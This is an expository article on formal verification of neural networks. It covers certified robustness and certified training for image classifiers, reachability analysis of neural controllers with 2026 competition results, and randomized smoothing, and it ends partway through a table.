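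Linear relaxations keep track of some of the connections between nodes. The best known are CROWN and DeepPoly, which Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, describe as mathematically identical. If the input *z* of a ReLU node can lie anywhere between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, CROWN encloses the node's output between two straight lines. The upper line is *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*). The lower line is *z* if *u* is larger than the absolute value of *l*, and 0 otherwise. CROWN then works backwards from the output, replacing each node by one of its lines, until only the inputs remain. In the example, *h*₁ ≥ *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *h*₂ ≤ 0.75(*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1), which gives

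*m* ≥ 0.25*x*₁ + 1.75*x*₂ + 1.45.

The right-hand side is lowest at (0, −1), where it equals −0.3. That is closer to the true value than −0.8, but it still doesn't prove the label. CROWN also needs more computation, which grows with the square of the network's depth because CROWN repeats the backward pass for every layer.

Branch and bound splits the problem into cases. Suppose the verifier splits on the second hidden node. If *x*₁ − *x*₂ is negative, *h*₂ is 0 and the margin is at least 2.2. If *x*₁ − *x*₂ is positive, *h*₂ equals *x*₁ − *x*₂ exactly, and the margin is at least

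(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 2.2 = 2*x*₂ + 2.2 ≥ 0.2.

Both cases are safe, so the verifier has proved the label. A large network may need a great many splits, so De Palma set a time limit. An image that reaches the limit counts as unproved.

### What relaxations cannot prove

CROWN uses only one of two valid lower lines. Using both, together with the upper line, encloses the node's possible behaviour in a triangle. This is the smallest convex shape (a shape without dents) that contains all of that behaviour, so no method that uses a separate convex shape for each node can enclose it more tightly.

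In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds that methods with this restriction can give. These bounds barely narrowed the gap between what fast verifiers could prove and what attacks could break, and the team concluded that this whole family of methods faces an inherent barrier.

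The small network is already beyond the barrier. At the input (1, −1), the triangle allows *h*₂ to be 2.25, although the real value is 2.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Label proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.8 | No |
| CROWN / DeepPoly | −0.3 | No |
| Triangle | −0.05 | No |
| Branch and bound, one split | 0.2 (exact) | Yes |

Relaxations that treat several nodes together can also overcome the barrier, but *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) says they require too much computation to be practical.

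Mirman and colleagues show a further limit of interval arithmetic using three points on a line, with −2 and 2 labeled negative and 0 labeled positive. Balls around these points don't overlap if their radius is below 1, and a network with one hidden layer can be robust on all such balls. But for any ReLU network, however large, interval arithmetic fails to prove the label on at least one of them.

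The proof is by contradiction. If interval arithmetic could prove every label, the network's output would be negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right, so it would have to be 0 at −1 and, by the same argument, at 1. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two points, the range that interval arithmetic computes for some interval strictly between them includes that output. Here, that interval fits inside a ball around 0 with a radius below 1, so the range computed for the ball also includes 0, and the proof of the positive label fails.

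Mirman and colleagues use this to explain the poor accuracy of certified networks. The three-point theorem seems too weak to explain it on its own, because it only rules out networks that can be certified at every radius up to the halfway point. It doesn't rule out a network that interval arithmetic can certify at radius 0.9, and in practice researchers certify at one fixed, small radius. Jovanović and colleagues also cite an earlier theorem by Baader and colleagues that networks certifiable with intervals can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely.

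Shallow networks face a stricter limit. If nine points lie in a row, 2 apart, with alternating labels, no network with a single hidden layer can be proved robust on all nine using interval analysis, even at radius 0.5.

### The paradox of certified training

Changing the network can make a fast method sufficient. If the output node in the example multiplied *h*₂ by −0.7 instead of −1, the interval calculation would give a lowest margin of 0 − 2.1 + 2.2 = 0.1, which proves the label. Certified training searches for such changes automatically. For each training image, it computes the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible score for every other label, then runs gradient descent on the loss for these scores. This loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training minimizes a lower bound because the attack may miss the worst change.

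One would expect tighter relaxations to produce better networks, because a loose bound penalizes a network for errors that it cannot make. Researchers kept finding the opposite. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same small MNIST network with five relaxations and measured its certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3:

| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy | Continuous? | Low sensitivity? |
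|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | Yes | Yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | No | Yes |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | No | No |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | Yes | No |
| CROWN / DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% | No | No |

DeepZ uses zonotopes, while hBox and CROWN-IBP (R) combine intervals with a tighter relaxation. Jovanović and colleagues measured each relaxation's tightness by applying it to the same ordinarily trained network and recording how much it could certify across a range of radii. Training with plain intervals produced the best network, even though they were the loosest relaxation.

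Jovanović and colleagues prove that with a perfect optimizer, a strictly tighter relaxation would always do at least as well as a looser one. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP but did worse, so the problem must be gradient descent failing to find the good networks, rather than the relaxations themselves. The researchers attribute this failure to two features of the loss surface, listed in the last two columns.

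One problem is discontinuity, where a small change in a weight makes the bound jump. Consider a network that outputs max(0, *x* + *w*) + 1, where *x* lies between −1 and 1 and training adjusts *w*. The lowest possible output is 1 for every *w* between −1 and 1, and intervals give exactly this bound. CROWN's lower bound is also 1 as long as *w* is at most 0. Just above 0, CROWN switches to the other lower line, and the bound drops to almost 0 before climbing back to 1 at *w* = 1. Gradient descent uses only the local slope, which doesn't reflect the drop. Large networks contain many such jumps.

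The other property is sensitivity, which is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. When the first-layer weights move in a fixed direction, an interval bound is piecewise linear. The slopes in CROWN and DeepZ are ratios of earlier bounds and multiply from layer to layer, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials. For a network with two hidden layers and 100 nodes per layer, the degree can reach 60,000 in the worst case. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

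Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the relaxations, but fixing one property usually made another worse, and none of the modified versions beat IBP. Their main evidence for the explanation is that the pattern in the table recurs across datasets and networks.

Balauca and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by smoothing the loss surface. They replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over small, normally distributed changes to the weights. They proved that this average is continuous and differentiable everywhere and that it makes local optima less sharp. Computing it exactly is infeasible, so they tried two approximations. One evaluates the loss at 256 randomly changed copies of the network and needs no gradients. The other averages the gradients at two copies and is up to 40 times faster.

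At small radii, smoothing put DeepPoly ahead of IBP. On MNIST with radius 0.1, ordinary training gave a certified accuracy of 91.2% with IBP and 90.0% with DeepPoly. With the faster kind of smoothing, DeepPoly reached 91.9% and IBP fell to 90.5%. The same complete verifier checked all of these networks, so the comparison doesn't depend on which relaxation suits which network. At larger radii, ordinary IBP training stayed ahead of DeepPoly with the slower kind of smoothing, by 77.2% to 74.3% on MNIST with radius 0.3 and by 25.7% to 22.2% on CIFAR-10 with radius 8/255. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii need the heavier restraint that loose bounds impose on a network. They also say that nobody knows whether discontinuity and sensitivity are the only causes of the paradox.

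The amount of computation DeepPoly needs has so far limited the practical benefit. On a CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million weights, at radius 2/255, smoothed DeepPoly training reached 59.3%, three points more than the best IBP-based method on that network. But IBP-based methods can train a network with 17 million weights, for which DeepPoly needs too much computation, and there they reach about 64%.

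### Training on bounds that are wrong on purpose

The leading methods avoid the paradox by keeping intervals and giving up soundness during training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe several of them:

- SABR runs an attack, then computes interval bounds only for a small box around the adversarial example it finds.
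- TAPS splits the network in two. It uses intervals for the first part and an attack for the second, so that the attack's underestimate offsets some of the overestimate from the intervals.
- MTL-IBP adds the two kinds of loss in fixed proportions: (1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × interval loss.

In the small example, an attack might find the input (2, −1), where the margin is lowest. A SABR box of radius 0.05 in that corner of the ball gives a lower bound on the margin of 0.9 − 3 + 2.2 = 0.1, which is close to the true minimum of 0.2. The full ball gave −0.8. Training with the smaller box is therefore unlikely to distort a network that is already robust. But the bound is unsound because it leaves out most of the ball, and in another network a dangerous input might lie outside the box.

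Training with overly optimistic bounds does not invalidate the final certificate. The training loss only determines the network's weights. After training, a sound verifier, usually one based on branch and bound, checks the finished network on the full ball around each test image. Its proof is valid regardless of how the weights were chosen. If the training bounds were too optimistic, the verifier proves robustness for fewer images, but it does not certify images on which the network isn't robust, barring numerical errors in the verifier itself.

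The interval part still matters. Melis and colleagues varied its weight α between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As they lowered α, clean accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then collapsed because the network had become too much like an adversarially trained one.

The newest methods also use the adversarially trained network as a teacher. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the certifiable student to imitate the teacher's internal features. Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT shows the student an attacked image and trains it to match the teacher's predictions for the clean version. CC-Dist generally keeps more accuracy on clean images, and AD-CERT certifies more images.

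### Networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity

Lipschitz networks replace the verifier with a property of the architecture. A function *F* is *L*-Lipschitz if

‖*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x*′‖

for all pairs of inputs. If a classifier's scores obey this in the ℓ2 distance, no change smaller than

margin / (√2 × *L*)

can alter the label. The √2 is there because the top score can fall while its closest rival rises. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress how cheap this certificate is, since the margin comes from a single run of the network.

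Computing a good value of *L* is harder. The usual method multiplies the constants of the individual layers, and the product can be far too large. The *x* − *x* network has a true constant of 0 because its output never changes, but each of its two layers has a constant of √2, so the product is 2. In an ordinary deep network, such overestimates make the certified radius extremely small.

Here too, researchers change the network, building its layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without changing any lengths. Each such layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and so does their product. Brau and colleagues group the techniques by how they enforce orthogonality. A penalty in the training loss makes the weights only approximately orthogonal, so the limit on *L* is not strict. A reparameterization lets training adjust an unconstrained matrix θ and computes the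 weights from it, for example as exp(θ − θᵀ), which is always orthogonal. A third technique changes the optimizer so that every step keeps the weights orthogonal.

A network with a known Lipschitz constant *L* can still have useless certificates. Brau and colleagues warn that unless training accounts for the margin, the certificates are "correct but close to zero". Training therefore penalizes any image whose margin is below √2 × *L* × ε, where ε is the radius the developer wants.

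Attention layers, the core of today's language models, don't fit this scheme. They multiply the input by quantities that depend on the input, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. Researchers have designed substitutes that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

The strongest Lipschitz results come from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*. Their optimizer keeps the network's weights orthogonal, and the network combines information from neighbouring pixels by shifting some of the channels by one position. Hu and colleagues prove that among convolutions that treat each channel separately, only such shifts (with or without a change of sign) preserve all distances. The design is efficient enough to train with two billion weights, whereas most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most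 32 million.

### The accuracy paid

The table gives the best results from these 2026 papers and those of SortNet, an older Lipschitz design for the ℓ∞ distance that still has the best result at the larger radius on CIFAR-10.

| Data | Ball | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% |
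| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 28.2% |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64×64 pixels | ℓ∞, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 rows are not comparable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allows each value to move by about 0.65 of a brightness step if the change is spread evenly, while an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 allows every value to move by two whole steps. LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 results also depend on extra training images from a generative model. Without them, its best certified accuracy at 36/255 was 73.2%.

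The ℓ∞ certificates are no longer very loose. An attack gives an upper limit on how many images are robust, and a proof gives a lower limit. For AD-CERT on CIFAR-10, these limits are 68.4% and 65.1% at radius 2/255, and 36.7% and 35.8% at radius 8/255. A perfect verifier could raise the proven share by at most about three percentage points at radius 2/255 and one at 8/255.

The drawback is now lost accuracy. Compared with an adversarially trained teacher of the same architecture, the AD-CERT student loses 9.5 points of clean accuracy at radius 2/255 and 19.9 points at 8/255. Its accuracy under attack falls much less, by 4.0 and 5.3 points. The teachers are themselves less accurate than ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, which label more than 95% of images correctly. A developer who wants proofs at 8/255 has to accept a classifier that is wrong on nearly half of all unmodified images.

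Progress on the ℓ∞ problem has been slow. In 2021 Mirman and colleagues gave 60.5% as the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, and the best figure is now less than five points higher. Larger Lipschitz networks have brought faster gains. On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1, LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of images, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network with 51 million weights. That radius comes from work on randomized smoothing, a rival method that adds noise to the input and gives a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, widening the network kept improving both clean and certified accuracy, but going from 64 to 128 layers hardly helped.

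Developers also have to choose the radius before training. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for the two radii, and clean accuracy is 16 points lower for the radius 1 network. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, an older Lipschitz network called AOL certifies 49.0% of images at radius 108/255, more than any LipNeXt network. But AOL's clean accuracy is 71.6%, while the largest LipNeXt network in that comparison reaches 85.0%.

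## Narrowing the question: reachability analysis

Robustness researchers ask only about changes within a small radius. Engineers who verify machines steered by neural networks narrow the question much further. They try to prove that nothing goes wrong during a few seconds of motion from a small region of starting states. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a simulated drone with four rotors had to climb to a target height and stay there. Its three position coordinates and three velocities could each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. A tool called JuliaReach could not prove that the drone would succeed. When its developers cut the range to ±0.004, it found a proof in 10 seconds. On this view, a proof for a small region is more useful than a result of "unknown" for a larger one, because an operator can act on the proof.

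### Following a whole set of states

The controller in these systems is a neural network that reads the machine's state at fixed intervals, often ten times a second, and outputs a command such as an acceleration. The machine applies that command until the next reading. A simulation follows one starting state through this loop. A verifier follows all of them at once:

1. Begin with a set that contains every permitted starting state.
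2. Enclose the controller's output, by computing a range that contains every command the network could give for a state in the set.
3. Enclose the motion, by computing a set that contains every state the machine could enter before the next reading under any of those commands.
4. Take the set at the end of that period and go back to step 2.

If none of the computed sets touches the unsafe region, the system is safe for the whole period. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the verifier has to show that a computed set lies entirely inside the goal region.

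In Sasaki and colleagues' cruise-control test, a car follows another that starts 79 to 100 metres ahead and suddenly brakes. The follower has to keep a safe distance for 5 seconds. Its controller has five layers of 20 neurons and gives a new command every 0.1 seconds. The verifier therefore goes through 50 rounds, and any looseness in one round carries into the next.

Suppose the state *x* lies between 1 and 1.2, the network outputs *u* = −*x*, and the next state is *x* + 0.5*u*. The true next state is 0.5*x*, which lies between 0.5 and 0.6. A verifier that records only the range of *u*, −1.2 to −1, computes a range of 0.4 to 0.7, which is 1.5 times as wide as the original when the true range has halved. After ten rounds, the computed range is about 58 times its original width, while the true range is about a thousandth of it. Linear relaxations of the controller, such as CROWN, avoid most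 of this error because they bound *u* by a formula in *x*, which lets the *x* terms cancel.

### The wrapping effect

The shape that the verifier uses to store the set causes a further loss of precision. Suppose a system rotates every state by 45 degrees per step, and the initial set is a square centred on the origin with its sides parallel to the axes. After one step the square stands on a corner. If the verifier can store only upright boxes, it has to enclose the tilted square in a box √2 times as wide as the original. The next step rotates this whole box, including the corners that no real state can reach, so the verifier needs a still larger box to enclose the result.

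After 20 steps the box is (√2)²⁰ = 1,024 times as wide as the original square. The true set has not grown, and the 20 turns of 45 degrees have put it back where it started. *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* uses this rotation to show that the excess can grow exponentially.

A good controller does not prevent this. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) examines systems that multiply the state by a fixed matrix *A* at each step and add a constant. The states converge if the spectral radius of *A* is below 1. (The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue, roughly the growth factor per step in the long run.) But interval arithmetic may still diverge if the spectral radius of |*A*|, the matrix of absolute values of *A*'s entries, is above 1. Suppose the system in the example also shrinks every state by a fifth at each step.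 The spectral radius is then 0.8 for *A* and 1.13 for |*A*|. After 20 steps the true set is about 1% of its original width, but the box is about 12 times as wide as at the start, so the verifier cannot rule out that this stable system diverges.

### Keeping the shape of the set

One remedy is to store the box in coordinates that turn with the set, which requires extra matrix calculations in each step. Another is to use zonotopes, whose shared unknowns record how the coordinates relate. Multiplying a zonotope by a matrix gives another zonotope exactly, so the 20 turns add no width. But the tool has to approximate curved motion and the bends in the network, and each approximation adds new unknowns. To keep their number manageable, the tool occasionally has to merge some of them, which makes the set larger again.

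Polynomial zonotopes also allow products and powers of the unknowns. The points (α, α²), with α between −1 and 1, form a piece of a parabola. A polynomial zonotope represents this curve exactly, whereas an ordinary zonotope is convex, so it must also cover the area inside the curve. Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that polynomial operations on such sets are exact. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which many controllers use in place of ReLU, is not a polynomial, so the tool has to replace it with one and add a guaranteed bound on the error.

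Most tools choose a Taylor polynomial, which matches the function and its derivatives at the centre of the set. Taylor models, another common way of storing sets, likewise combine a polynomial with an interval that contains the error. A Taylor polynomial is accurate near its centre but can be very inaccurate further out. The sigmoid is smooth for all real numbers, but it becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers ±π*i*, so its Taylor series around 0 converges only within a distance of π. On the range from −4 to 4, Xie and Alanwar found an error of 0.82 with a polynomial of degree 4, 2.1 with degree 8 and about 700 with degree 32. The sigmoid's values all lie between 0 and 1, so the extra computation spent on a higher degree makes the enclosure useless.

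Xie and Alanwar use Chebyshev polynomials instead, which fit the function across the whole range. The approximation error is 0.031 at degree 4 and less than one ten-billionth at degree 32. In a test with a damped oscillator, the Taylor version lost its certificate at step 17 of 100 and returned "unknown". The Chebyshev version, with everything else the same, proved that the system stays within its limits and reaches its goal.

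The change helped less in complete control loops than you would expect from those errors. At degree 4, the widest starting set the method could certify grew by 2–22% on most of the systems, and by up to 67% on one with a neural controller. When the motion was polynomial, the two versions gave identical results.

### Splitting the set, joining the steps, working backwards

Engineers can also cut the starting set into pieces and verify each one separately. This works well against errors from curvature, which shrink faster than the pieces do, but does little against wrapping. If we cut the rotating square into 100 smaller squares, the width of each still grows 1,024-fold in 20 steps, so the resulting boxes are 102 times as wide as the original square. The number of pieces also multiplies with each dimension split. A tool called CROWN-Reach proved the full drone benchmark this way in 58 minutes,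 with 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 pieces. CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, took 33 seconds.

Symbolic multi-step analysis reduces wrapping by drawing a box only after several steps, rather than after each one. The verifier encodes those steps in one optimization problem and finds the lowest and highest value of each coordinate at the end. In the rotation example, a single problem covering all 20 steps would return the original square. But the problem has to contain a copy of the controller and of the motion for each step, and the solving time can rise steeply. Practical tools therefore join perhaps ten steps, draw a box and start again from it.

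Backward analysis starts from the unsafe region or the goal and works back through earlier steps. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) use forward analysis for at least three quarters of the steps and backward analysis for the rest. To show that the system avoids danger, they compute a set containing every state that might enter the unsafe region in the remaining steps, and check that the forward set does not overlap it. To show that the system reaches its goal, they compute a set of states that are certain to reach it, and check that the forward set fits inside. This second set may leave out some states that reach the goal, but it must not include any that miss it, because that would invalidate the proof.

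Working backwards has its own source of looseness, because the system's earlier state is unknown and the verifier has to start by treating the entire operating range as possible. Akinwande and colleagues use the first, loose answer as a smaller starting range, solve again, and repeat until the answer stops improving. For a rotating rigid body with six state variables, this made the backward set about 200 times smaller. The final set was more than 2,900 times smaller than one from an earlier tool, partly because that tool often ran out of time.

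The combination saved time only on some problems. For a simple model of a car, FABRIC proved each property four to seven times faster than forward analysis alone. But one forward run proves both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each, so proving both is two to four times faster. On the rotating body, proving both took up to twice as long as with forward analysis alone. On TORA, a cart attached to a spring and steadied by a rotating weight, forward analysis alone finished within about 3 seconds, and adding backward analysis made it slower.

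### What four tools could prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition in which developers run their verifiers on the same problems and hardware. In its 2026 category for neural controllers, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The numbers in the table are the seconds each tool needed for a proof. "Violated" means the tool found a run that breaks the specification, and a dash means the developers reported no result.

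| Benchmark | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 20 s | 9.0 | 2.9 | – | 66 |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | 5 s | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Car (unicycle model) | 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 1 s | 4.1 | 0.65 | Violated | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, wide limits | 1 s | Unknown | 67 | – | 825 |
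| Double pendulum, narrow limits | 0.4 s | Violated | Violated | – | Violated |
| Airplane | 2 s | Violated | Violated | – | Violated |
| Attitude control | 3 s | 5.2 | 3.2 | Unclear | 7.2 |
| Drone (quadrotor) | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | – | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | Unknown | – | – | Unknown |
| Navigation, standard controller | 6 s | 412 | 135 | – | Unknown |
| Navigation, robust controller | 6 s | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
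| CartPole | 10 s | 227, reduced range | Unknown | – | – |

The twelfth benchmark, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, has several starting conditions with different results. At least one tool settled each of ten benchmarks, counting this one, sometimes by finding a violation. No tool proved the docking or CartPole benchmark for the full starting range. CORA's developers write that their simulations of the docking spacecraft look stable but that the computed set "explodes over time". The 2025 competition used the same 12 benchmarks, and the verdicts have hardly changed since then.

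The single pendulum seems to contradict itself, with three proofs and one violation. The reason is that immrax answers a different question. It assumes that the controller reacts continuously, and in that version the pendulum can fail to reach the permitted range of angles within the half second allowed. (For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues record immrax's result as a violation in their table and as a proof in their text.)

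As with image classifiers, training can make the proof easier. The two navigation controllers have the same size and task, but the developers trained the robust one on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the other one.

These questions involve only small controllers and small sets of starting states. No controller has more than five hidden layers or a thousand neurons. In the car benchmark, the starting position can vary by 0.05 along each axis, the speed by 0.01, and the heading by 0.01 radians, or about half a degree. An engineer would need about 25 million such starting sets to cover all headings, a 1-by-1 square of positions, and a range of speeds of width 1. At 7 seconds each, JuliaReach would take more than five years to check them on one machine.

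### Computing on a grid instead

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability avoids wrapping because it computes a value for every state instead of carrying a set forward. The engineer first chooses a function *l*(*x*) that is positive for acceptable states and zero or negative for failures, usually the distance to the nearest failure. The value *V*(*x*, *t*) is the lowest *l* that the system would reach between time *t* and the end if it started from *x* under worst-case disturbances and sensor errors. The unsafe set consists of exactly those states whose value is zero or below.

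The computer works backwards on a grid of states. At the final time *T*, *V* equals *l*. For each earlier moment, the computer finds where the worst disturbance would take the system from each grid point, looks up the value there, and keeps the smaller of that value and *l*(*x*). In continuous time, this rule becomes the equation

min{∂*V*/∂*t* + *H*, *l* − *V*} = 0,

where *H* is the fastest rate at which disturbances and errors can push the system towards lower values. The boundary of the unsafe set can have any shape that the grid is fine enough to show.

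The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per dimension, a system with three state variables needs a million points, one with four needs 100 million, and the drone, which has 12, would need 10²⁴. Some researchers instead train a neural network to approximate the value function, but they then need a statistical correction to regain a guarantee.

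For small systems the improvement can be large. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) compares a grid-based framework, RoVer-CoRe, with NNV, a popular toolbox that propagates sets. Both had to find the states from which a rover might hit a round obstacle if its position estimate was off by up to half a metre in each direction and its heading estimate by up to 0.1 radians. For a horizon of half a second, NNV's set had 1.9 times the volume of RoVer-CoRe's. For 2.5 seconds it had 3.2 times the volume, because the wrapping had accumulated. A more precise setting of NNV still gave twice the volume at 1 second and was infeasible for longer horizons.

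RoVer-CoRe's set is also somewhat too large, because Lin and colleagues used a sound verifier to bound the network's commands at each grid point. NNV's set therefore probably exceeds the true set by more than these ratios. But the rover has only three state variables, so the comparison provides little evidence about systems too big for a grid.

### A robot with nowhere to go

An over-large set can stop a machine altogether. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studies this "freezing robot" problem in robots that have to cross a crowd. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours, even though a usable path typically exists.

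Trautman's thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), describes planners that predict each pedestrian's path separately. The predictions get looser the further ahead they look, so the regions where people might be grow until they fill the room and leave the robot no clear path. These planners use probabilities rather than guaranteed reachable sets, but the effect on the robot is the same, and it can be harmful. In one run, a robot that was trying to make way for people drove into a wall.

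Trautman shows that better predictions do not solve the problem, because a planner can freeze even with exact predictions of where each person will walk. If people approach shoulder to shoulder, they leave no gap, and the planner finds no path through. Real people step aside for one another, but the planner's model leaves that out. Trautman built a model in which people and the robot make room for each other, and tested it in a university dining hall as part of 488 runs. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one.

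Computing the reachable set more precisely helps only if the computation made the set too large. Here, much of the excess comes from assuming that people will not react to the robot. Dropping that assumption means relying on them to react, and a person looking at a phone may not step aside. An engineer who wants a guarantee against every possible movement of the crowd may have to accept a robot that does not move.

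### How much a small proof covers

The range reductions in ARCH-COMP multiply across dimensions, so the starting set shrinks more than any single range does. CORA proved the CartPole benchmark with each of four starting ranges cut to 40%, which leaves 2.6% of the original set. JuliaReach's proof for the drone cuts six ranges to 1%, which leaves one part in a trillion. CORA's developers disclose the reduction, but their results table still shows a tick for CartPole, with an asterisk after the benchmark's name. JuliaReach's developers entered the drone as "unknown" and mentioned the smaller proof in the text, which is the safer way to report it. Engineers can still search for failures outside the proved region. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls this falsification and notes that it can find bugs but gives no guarantee.

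Narrowing the question is reasonable when something keeps the system within the range the proof covers. A machine could check its own state and hand control to the network only if that state lies inside the proved set. Lin and colleagues do something similar with a rover that loses track of its position in the dark. They compute how long it can safely drive from each state with its headlights off, and the rover switches them on before that time runs out. The proof covers only short periods of darkness, which is enough because the rover never drives in the dark for longer. A short horizon also matters less if the system ends each period back inside the set where it started, because the same proof then applies again.

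In the collision-avoidance benchmark, the pilot receives advice such as "do not climb" and may respond with any of several accelerations. Nobody can enforce the pilot's choice, and the specification requires safety for all of them. Tools that cannot handle so many combinations may assume that the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, or always the worst. For an aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved safety with the middle choice and found a violation with the worst one. JuliaReach analysed only the middle choice and reported the case as verified. That proof is correct, but it does not cover real pilots, who may choose other accelerations.

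The same applies to sensor errors. Lin and colleagues verified a controller that steers an aircraft from camera images, over 20 seconds of taxiing from one starting state. They took the range of permitted errors from simulated runway images. The aircraft stays on the runway if the range covers 99.68% of the errors on those images, but the worst errors can push it off if the range covers 99.7%.

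## Replacing certainty with a stated probability

Lin and colleagues' proof for the taxiing aircraft leaves out the rarest sensor errors. Some researchers would build a small chance of failure into the guarantee itself, because they prefer an openly weaker guarantee that works for large systems to a certain one that works only for small systems. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) add in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that most inputs are not attacks, so running a lengthy certification on every one wastes computing time. Using a weaker guarantee is fair to users only if developers tell them about it, and not all developers do.

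A developer can give up certainty by degrees. For an image classifier and a fixed radius, the options are, from strongest to weakest:

- Certain for every input. If the verifier certifies an image, no change within the radius alters the label.
- High confidence for every input. The verifier makes the same statement about each image, but it relies on random sampling and has a small chance, say 0.1%, of drawing a misleading sample.
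- True on average over inputs. At most 5% of future images, say, get a false certificate. This is a marginal guarantee, and it promises nothing about any particular image.

### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing gives high confidence for every input. It makes many copies of an image, adds fresh normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. The noisy copies of two similar images have largely overlapping distributions, so the vote cannot change much between them.

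Suppose the winning label gets a share *p* of the votes. If an attacker moves the image by an ℓ2 distance *r*, the share is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. The worst possible network has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, with the winning label on one side and other labels on the other. For *p* = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and *r* = 0.25, the formula gives 78%. The label is safe while its share stays above one half, so the certified radius is

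*r* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*),

or 0.64 in this example.

The formula uses only the network's votes, so it works for a model of any size, including one that the verifier can only query over the internet, and no looseness builds up from layer to layer. But the certificate covers the voting classifier, not the original network, and the network has to recognise very noisy images. At σ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the noise is half the full brightness range. Zargarbashi and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a common image network, that its developers had trained on such noise. Even at radius 0, the vote gave a confident and correct label for only 60% of ImageNet images.

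Nobody knows *p* exactly, so the verifier estimates it from a sample and uses a lower bound. If 1,755 of 1,950 noisy copies get the same label, the observed share is 90%, but the lower bound on *p* at 99.9% confidence is about 0.877. Using this bound instead of the observed share reduces the certified radius from 0.64 to 0.58.

### The cap set by sampling

The sample size also limits how large a radius smoothing can certify, even when every copy gets the same label. If a label's true share is *p*, all *n* copies get that label with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99.9% confidence, *n* matching labels therefore show only that *p* is at least 0.001^(1/*n*).

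| Unanimous runs | Lower bound on *p* | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
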